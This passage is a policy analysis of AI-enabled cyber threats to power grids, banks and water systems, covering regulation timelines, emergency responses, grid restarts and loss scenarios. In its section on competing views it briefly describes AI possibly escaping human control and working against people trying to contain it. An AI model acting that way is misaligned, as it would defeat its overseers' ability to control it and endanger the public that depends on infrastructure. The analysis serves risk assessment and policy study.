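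Bank supervisors have traditionally examined one bank at a time, so they can miss a supplier that many banks share. The EU's resilience act lets supervisors inspect such suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named the first 19. The British rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, so a company can be important to many banks without being covered by the rules.

The grid standard is the clearest example of how long each stage of a rule takes. The federal energy regulator proposed it in January 2022 because existing rules focused more on keeping intruders out of control networks than on detecting them once inside. NERC sent a draft in June 2024, and the regulator approved it a year later. Control centres have until October 2028 to buy and install the equipment, and other sites have until 2030. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every four months, it would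 double about 20 times in the almost seven years between the proposal and the 2028 deadline. That is a millionfold increase, from a one-minute task to one of more than eight working years. The calculation is not a sound basis for a forecast, but it shows that regulators cannot base a rule on what AI can do when they propose it.

Rules do not always need to keep pace with AI. CIP-015-1 requires companies to monitor for unusual network traffic, which is useful whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. A rule that required protection against a particular model's abilities would become outdated much sooner. Slow rules do the most damage when the technology changes who has to act or how quickly, as with the data centres that grid standards did not require to stay connected during disturbances.

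In the United States, much of the guidance on AI in infrastructure is still voluntary. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, argues in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that regulators should make some of it compulsory without waiting for a new law. She wants operators to ensure that people can override an AI agent, to record everything it does, and to isolate it to limit the harm it can do if compromised. She also wants the agencies responsible for each sector to set their own standards, since a hospital and a power company face different risks.

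### What governments changed after the emergencies

Authorities with existing powers moved much faster. PHP's maintainers released their patch on 21 October, and CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday 29 October, eight days later, to deal with the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). CISA set the deadline although nobody yet knew how many attacks had succeeded. The deadline did not cover the banks or power companies that used the same software.

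*White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House had already created Gold Eagle in July as a central clearing house to share information about software flaws found by AI and help repair them. After the November outages, the White House turned to staffing. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that CISA dropped limits on hiring and planned to add 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others. Mother Jones reports that the agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which had also proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million. The planned hires would replace little more than half of those lost, and new staff need time to learn the job.

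President Trump also removed the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. On 26 November the White House announced a wider plan in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The plan includes the first update in more than 35 years to security standards for military and intelligence systems, according to a summary by the Syrian state news agency SANA, *لأول مرة منذ أكثر من 35 عاماً.. البيت الأبيض يطلق خطة* (2026).

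On 2 December the government urged infrastructure companies to adopt encryption that can resist future quantum computers. In the same statement, it denied any "immediate and widespread threat" from advances in AI (The Blaze, *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems*, 2026). The government is trying to act while there is still time, because replacing the encryption in old equipment is slow.

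It is less clear that outages had risen enough to require new measures. Rob Karas, a senior CISA official, compared the outages of the week in November with those of the previous 52 weeks and found that they were up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). His comparison is better evidence than the list of famous failures because it has a consistent baseline. However, a few large outages can do more harm than many small ones. In *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026), Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, suggested that attention to flaws found by AI may have overshadowed the need to withstand technical failures of every kind.

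The response of financial authorities is harder to trace. After the outages, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked lenders how they had been affected and whether they were communicating more with customers, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Another source said at least one major bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches.

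Supervisors could make that rush worse by treating all flaws as equally urgent. CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) cites a count by Josh Bressers of VulnCheck of 100,000 flaws published in 2026. Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent. Suppose a bank has 1,000 flaws to patch, and each hurried patch has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage. The bank can expect ten outages if it hurries every patch, but only 0.14 if it hurries just the 14 or so for flaws that attackers are using. It still has to patch the rest, since attackers may start using those flaws later, but it can take time to test those patches first.

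### Decisions made in advance

An organisation can save more time by deciding in advance who may act than by writing rules faster. At the waterworks in the earlier example, the motors would last only 20 minutes, but the operators needed 30 to save them, including 20 for diagnosis and permission. If the shift engineer may shut the plant down as soon as a certain alarm sounds, the response takes 10 minutes, with 5 to notice the alarm and 5 to act. The operators would then finish 10 minutes before the motors fail instead of 10 minutes after, without any new technology.

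Someone on every shift therefore needs the authority to disconnect a system, and a deputy needs to know when to take over. In November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was able to halt departures within about 18 minutes, before anyone knew which router was at fault. Knight Capital's staff saw the firm's losses growing in 2012 but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. An organisation also has to promise not to punish staff who act reasonably on a false alarm, or they may still call a manager before disconnecting anything.

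A full diagnosis could take especially long if AI was involved. Karas described a test in which his team asked an AI system to take apart a web application. The system found a way to run commands on it remotely, and three specialists with 60 years' combined experience had not worked out how. If an attacker's program did the same, the defenders would have to isolate the application first and study it afterwards.

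Some actions have to start without any person's approval. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, cited by Ewbank, found that in 2025 attackers needed less than 30 minutes on average to get into a network and begin moving through it. The fastest cases took only seconds. Booz Allen sells a product to counter such attacks, so it has an interest in reporting short times. A company can let software isolate one computer immediately, because a mistake affects one person and staff can reverse it. Letting software disconnect a whole payment system is much riskier.

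Suppose automatic disconnection at a bank prevents one $10 million attack every four years, saving an average of $2.5 million a year. Each false alarm stops payments for an hour and costs $200,000. Five false alarms a year cost $1 million, so the automatic trigger is worthwhile. Twenty cost $4 million, so the bank would do better to have someone check each alarm, even though this sometimes lets an attack succeed. The two choices cost the same at 12.5 false alarms a year.

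That calculation leaves out the risk that many banks buy the same trigger and one misleading signal sets them all off. An attacker who learns which signal sets off the trigger can also fake it and make a bank shut down its own service. Banks can reduce both risks by using different triggers, requiring two independent signals and limiting how much a program may disconnect at once.

A disconnected system also needs a manual fallback. In December 2015, attackers opened breakers at three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies had to run parts of their grids manually for months. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and enough staff knew how to use them. A company that had replaced both with automation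 would have taken longer to restore power.

Exercises can show whether a fallback would work before anyone needs it. In 2024 the European Central Bank tested 109 banks on a scenario in which an attack had already corrupted the databases of their main systems. It required 28 of them to carry out an actual recovery, then visited those banks. The banks generally had response and recovery plans, but supervisors found that they could improve, including in meeting their own recovery targets and judging their dependence on outside suppliers. A written plan alone would not have exposed those weaknesses. The test is good evidence that banks should rehearse, but it does not measure how much time rehearsing would save in a real attack.

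AI can help with the preparation. Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at the American standards institute NIST, told the conference where Karas spoke that AI was helping the government model how it would maintain essential services if the electricity grid failed. Planners could simulate hundreds of scenarios and rehearse the worst few with people.

### Whether to slow AI development

AI developers could slow down if institutions cannot move much faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have also called for a coordinated slowdown, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

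Some researchers want to go further. After METR published its report on Anthropic, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, called for a pause until developers had much better safeguards. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi writes that people could lose control over the future in 2027, though he thinks this unlikely. He argues that a good plan must not need more time than that, but must also work if progress is slower. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most extreme short-term predictions as outliers even among people who worry about such risks.

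The case for slowing down holds even if those predictions are wrong. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, task length would grow 8-fold during a two-year rule-making process instead of 64-fold. Utilities would have more time to replace equipment before attackers could use better models against it. But existing models would keep finding flaws, so a slowdown alone would not clear the backlog of repairs.

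Critics argue that a slowdown would also delay better tools for defenders. Anne Neuberger says AI already helps companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House in November for faster development of AI defences and for strong security standards for autonomous agents. The objection is weaker if developers delay only a model's public release and let defenders use it first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening AI for defence. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, funded that work.

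AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If only American companies paused for six months, competitors might erase most of that lead, and attackers could download the resulting models. A slowdown that included those competitors would need a way to verify compliance. METR's work at Anthropic is an early test of such inspection, and six METR staff are due to receive access similar to that of Anthropic employees. But companies still decide which inspectors to admit, and Anthropic's redactions show how much an inspector may be unable to publish.

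Another argument against a slowdown is that companies already adopt AI slowly enough to give society time. *Converging Risks* calls this the "normal technology" view, in which AI spreads gradually through institutions as electricity did. Naam found that the tasks AI could do reliably were short, which supports this view, as does the scarcity of AI assistants in grid control rooms. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect that AI mistakes inside infrastructure will remain limited for some years, but a weaker reason to expect slow attacks, because criminals do not need a regulator's approval or a safety test. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. A power company that takes two years to approve an AI tool is safer from the tool's mistakes during that time, but it must also face faster attackers without the tool.

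## 2021 to 2026: How severe a failure across sectors could become

The harm from a large failure depends more on how long it lasts than on how fast it begins. The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds in April 2025, but all of Spain had power again within 16 hours. The Texas grid did not collapse in February 2021, but some Texans had no electricity for four days, and people died as a result.

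Harm also grows faster than the length of a blackout, because reserves cover the first part of it. If a town's water tower holds a day's supply, a 30-hour blackout leaves the taps dry for 6 hours and a 60-hour blackout leaves them dry for 36. Doubling the length of the blackout makes the water shortage six times as long. Hospitals with a few days of diesel and phone masts with a few hours of battery power face the same problem.

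### Texas, February 2021

In the week of 14 February 2021, severe cold during Winter Storm Uri stopped power stations across Texas and neighbouring states. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a presentation by the federal energy regulator's staff, reports that the area run by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, lacked an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation for more than two days. That was nearly half of the area's highest winter demand.

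Early on 15 February ERCOT began ordering blackouts, which peaked at 20,000 megawatts. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) calls this the largest cut operators had ever made by hand in the United States. More than 4.5 million people lost power. The cuts continued for nearly three days, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021).

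Without the power cuts, the grid's frequency would have kept falling until more power stations disconnected to protect themselves. NBC DFW, a Texas television station, reports that the grid was within minutes of an uncontrolled blackout. ERCOT's operators acted in time to prevent one, unlike FirstEnergy's in 2003, but could not end the shortage.

ERCOT meant the blackouts to rotate, so that each neighbourhood would lose power only briefly. Rotation becomes harder as the cut grows. Suppose customers want 60,000 megawatts and the operator has to cut 20,000, but 35,000 megawatts flow through lines that also serve hospitals and other protected users. The whole cut then falls on the lines carrying the other 25,000 megawatts, and each neighbourhood on them would be without power 80 per cent of the time, or about 19 hours a day.

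The blackouts also cut power to sites that produce and process natural gas, the fuel for many power stations. ERCOT had not expected its deliberate power cuts to shut down such sites, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary by an association of Minnesota utilities. Some gas sites lost power because of the weather and others because of ERCOT's orders. Investigators could not tell how much gas was lost to those cuts, because nobody had identified many of the critical sites beforehand.

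This loop can make a shortage larger. If every 100 megawatts of cuts stops enough gas to shut down another 20 megawatts of generation, the operator has to make up for that loss with more cuts, which stop more gas. The total is:

Total cut = first cut / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of each cut that returns as lost generation. A first cut of 10,000 megawatts grows to 12,500 if f is 0.2 and to 20,000 if f is 0.5. Nobody knows the value for Texas. A list of gas sites that operators must not disconnect would bring f close to zero, and Texas later set up a committee to map these sites.

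### Restarting a grid and replacing its equipment

If the Texas grid had collapsed, its operators would have needed a black start, the process of restarting a grid that has no power. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any, so operators begin with a few that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric plants or those with diesel generators. They use these to energise a line to the next station, then connect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand equal.

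Each step of a restart requires the control room, the power station and the substation to agree on what to connect and when. If a newly started station can supply only 50 more megawatts and a substation connects 100 megawatts of demand, the station may shut down and the crews have to begin again. Without working telephones or radios, crews may have to send people between sites to pass on messages. Failed voice links slowed the recovery from the Iberian blackout. Phone masts with eight hours of battery power would run out before a 16-hour restart was finished.

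A neighbouring grid can also supply the electricity for a restart. Texas has few connections to other grids, and the official investigation recommended that ERCOT study building more.

Replacing damaged equipment can take far longer than restarting a grid. Manufacturers usually build large power transformers to order, and delivery takes roughly one to four years. In The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany*, Martin Braun, who directs the Fraunhofer energy research institute IEE, distinguishes equipment that crews can quickly repair or bypass from major parts that take a long time to replace. He considers spare parts, repair logistics, secure communications and practised restart procedures essential.

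Losing transformers often causes a long electricity shortage rather than a total blackout. For example, a city that needs 1,000 megawatts at peak times and receives it through five 300-megawatt transformers could lose one without cutting anyone off. If it lost two, it could supply only 900 megawatts, and if it lost three, only 600. Without spares or another supply route, the city would have to ration electricity until new transformers arrived.

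### What loss scenarios assume

In 2015, before today's AI models, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published a scenario in which hackers attack the power grid of the northeastern United States. According to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout Lloyd's Report on Implications of Attack on U.S. Power Grid*, the attack leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. without power. The blackout shuts ports, disrupts transport and water supplies, and causes more deaths as health and safety systems fail.

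NBC News' *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion* reports an estimated economic loss of at least $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario. The researchers placed the scenario within the once-in-200-years range for which insurers should prepare. An event with a 0.5 per cent chance each year has about a 5 per cent chance of happening within ten years. But no attack of this size has occurred, so the estimated likelihood is based on judgment rather than a count of past events.

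GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that to cause $100 billion in losses, an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine provides a rough check. That attack cut power to 225,000 customers, for a total of 1.35 million customer-hours if each outage lasted six hours. GovAI's scenario comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many.

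The Swiss civil protection office has modelled a smaller blackout lasting up to four days, in which two million people have no power at all for two days. HeadTopics' *KI-Cyberangriffe auf Schweizer Infrastruktur* reports an estimate of about 320 deaths, from causes such as traffic accidents, candle fires and failing home ventilators.

| Scenario | Assumed disruption | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
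| Lloyd's and Cambridge | 93 million people lose power | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
| GovAI | About 100 million people lose power for roughly a week | $100 billion |
| Swiss civil protection office | Blackout of up to four days; two million people without any power for two | 500 million francs in damage and 2.7 billion in lost output |

The lowest loss in the Lloyd's scenario is about $2,600 for each person cut off, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's. Assumptions about repair times and indirect losses, such as those from closed ports, can change an estimate more than the number of people affected does.

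The Swiss office has also modelled an attack on financial companies. In its scenario, card terminals and most cash machines fail for two days, and about four million people have trouble with cash and online services for three days. Households with some banknotes could manage that long if shops stayed open, but shops that could not pay their suppliers would have growing difficulties.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle that prevents an attack causing $100 billion of damage. The main difficulty is coordinating many different skills across attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The leading states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation or escalation deters them outside wartime. GovAI expects that AI capable of giving less skilled attackers the same ability would probably create worse dangers in other fields. It therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger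 for costly safeguards and suggests that attacks causing $10 billion of damage, which seem much easier, may be a better one.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists used a common formula from national security to describe how AI changes such risks:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people or groups who might cause harm, and their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means weaknesses in technology, institutions or oversight, and consequence means the harm that follows. The polio virus still exists, but vaccination greatly lowered the risk by reducing people's vulnerability and the spread of the virus.

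The Federation argues that AI may raise all three factors. It can make attackers more capable, and a sufficiently autonomous system might itself become a threat. It can add complexity that operators do not understand, which makes systems more vulnerable. It can also speed up events and spread them between sectors, which makes the consequences worse. If attackers make ten serious attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Doubling all three factors raises it to $80 million.

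The Federation warns that its formula is a rule of thumb and "not a literal equation", partly because attackers adapt. Suppose two power companies each face five attacks a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, so attackers succeed once a year on average. If one company halves its vulnerability, the formula gives an average of 0.75 successes a year. But if the attackers aim all ten attacks at the other company, they still succeed once a year on average.

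Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when vulnerability and consequence rise together, as they did in the Texas cold. Suppose that on nine days in ten, a grid has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing and a failure would cost $100 million. On the tenth day, which is very cold, the chance is 2 per cent and the cost is $5 billion. Multiplying the average chance, 0.29 per cent, by the average cost, $590 million, gives an expected loss of $1.7 million a day. Calculating the expected loss for each kind of day, then weighting by how often each occurs, gives the correct figure of $10.1 million, almost six times as much.

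The formula also fits accidents poorly. The Texas failure had no attacker, so a narrow reading would put the threat, and therefore the risk, at zero. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly object to multiplying every factor in AI risk, since harm can occur even when one factor is absent. The three headings are still useful as a checklist, because a company that cannot reduce the threat may be able to repair its weaknesses or shorten an outage.

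### Two weeks without services, or slow change?

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI research company Elicit, thinks it plausible that AI-powered attacks could target power, finance, the internet or water within a year. He warned of this in October 2026, after the attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* reports that he advises people to prepare for two weeks of major disruption. His list includes 14 gallons of water per person, food, cash for several weeks, satellite internet and backup power costing $1,250 to $5,000.

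Stuhlmüller gave no evidence for the one-year date, and the blackouts of 2003, 2021 and 2025 were much shorter than two weeks. But his advice does not depend entirely on his forecast. In cash.ch's *Angriffe auf Stromnetz*, Herbert Saurugg, an Austrian specialist in blackout preparation, also recommends supplies for 14 days, without mentioning AI. For a household that thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of needing its supplies, $100 of water and food is worthwhile if it would prevent at least $5,000 of harm. A $5,000 power system would have to prevent at least $250,000 of harm.

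Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the danger is smaller than people like to imagine but greater than most realise. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* includes him among the specialists who say that theoretical catastrophes distract from attacks already under way. He still expects attacks on operational technology to kill people, and he believes that defenders could win but will not.

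Lee starts from attacks that people carried out without today's AI. In 2017 hackers linked to Russia targeted the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attack could have caused a major accident, but their program unexpectedly shut the plant down. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* reports Lee's concern that such groups could feed years of experience into an AI model and attack on a larger scale. The concern is credible, but it does not show that several sectors would fail for weeks.

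Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a "reasonable worst case" in which an attack with some AI involvement accidentally gets out of control. He bases this scenario on WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs from 2017. WannaCry infected computers in more than 150 countries, and NotPetya spread far beyond its original targets in Ukraine and caused about $10 billion of damage. In a larger version, ambulances would have to turn back and shops would be unable to take payments. This is easier to imagine than a coordinated attack on hundreds of substations, because a program that spreads by itself needs much less organisation.

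These forecasts partly reflect different beliefs about AI, which the Federation groups into three views. People who see AI as a "mirage" think companies exaggerate what it can do, and worry about money wasted on systems that don't work. Those with the "normal technology" view expect change to take decades. Those with the "autonomous power" view think AI could become an actor in its own right within years and escape human control.

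Slow adoption of AI would limit its mistakes inside infrastructure more than it would limit attackers. The autonomous power view allows for greater harm, because a capable system might work against the people trying to contain it. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the American policy institute CSIS, describes power, banks and telephones failing together in 2030 and calls this "unnervingly plausible". That does not establish how likely the scenario is, especially since it requires several systems to fail and stay down.

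The views also differ on how much evidence governments should wait for. Governments can learn from small failures and adjust if AI spreads slowly, but if it could become uncontrollable within years, proof might arrive too late to act on. The Federation recommends policies that would help in either case, such as better testing of AI and more technical staff in government.

### From disruption to permanent catastrophe

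Even a blackout of several weeks would be far from a permanent catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as permanent: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. Anyone who claims that an infrastructure failure could lead to one of these has to explain how the failure spreads, why people cannot stop it, and why survivors cannot rebuild.

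Their accounting separates these questions:

P(permanent) = p × (1 − Q) + r

Here p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if one happens. The last term, r, covers permanent outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as people gradually handing decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. If p were 10 per cent and Q were 99 per cent, the first term would be 0.1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate p, Q or r. They point out that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

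Many systems can fail together because of a common cause, so to show a cascade, investigators need to trace how one failure caused the next and show that the second system would otherwise have kept working. In Texas, frozen gas equipment and frozen power stations had a common cause, while a gas site that stopped after ERCOT cut its power was part of a cascade. Both kinds of failure happened on the same days, so investigators cannot tell them apart by date alone.

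Shared weaknesses can make a catastrophe more likely by disabling several safeguards at once. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. If all three also need the same telephone network, which has a 5 per cent chance of being down in the emergency, the chance that all three fail rises to about 5.1 per cent. Failed communications can also prevent a country from sending engineers and spare parts where they are needed, even if it has enough of both.

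### What limits the harm, and what could remove the limits

Varied equipment makes a large attack harder. Suppose an attacker has to disable 50 substations, and each attempt has an independent 90 per cent chance of success. All 50 would succeed only about 0.5 per cent of the time. If all the substations use the same controller and one exploit either works on all of them or on none, the chance could be as high as 90 per cent. Variety helps less if the attacker doesn't need every attempt to succeed. An attacker who needs only 40 of the 50 would succeed about 99 per cent of the time even if the attempts were independent.

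Power companies could lose this protection by buying the same controllers or relying on the same AI model. AI could also weaken it even if the equipment stays the same. Attacks on industrial systems used to take long preparation and specialist knowledge, but models can now help attackers study the manuals of unfamiliar machines. GovAI identified the work of organising attacks on many different targets as the main obstacle, and this would matter less if AI agents could do much of that work reliably.

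Manual operation shortens an outage when computers fail but the equipment survives, provided there are enough people to do it. If 30 crews each need two hours per substation, including the drive, they can restore 30 substations in two hours but need 20 hours for 300. Automation can reduce both the number of crews and the practice they get. The Federation warns that people may supervise AI less carefully as it becomes more reliable, so they could be least prepared on the rare occasions when they have to take over.

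Regional separation can keep a failure from spreading. Switzerland has about 2,500 water suppliers, so an attack on one is unlikely to stop water across the country. Germany's grid has many connections, but operators run it to survive the loss of any one major component. In September 2026 saboteurs caused a short circuit at a substation in Bergheim that knocked five generating units offline, but it did not cause a nationwide blackout. Braun thinks attacks could cause long regional outages, but that a long national outage would require several failures at once and the failure of the protections meant to contain them.

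Separation also means that a region gets little help from its neighbours, as happened in Texas. More power lines would bring more help but could also carry some disturbances further. Even a region with no outside power lines may use the same software, cloud services and AI models as the rest of the world. WannaCry spread across borders through computer networks, and a faulty update or an automated attack could do the same.
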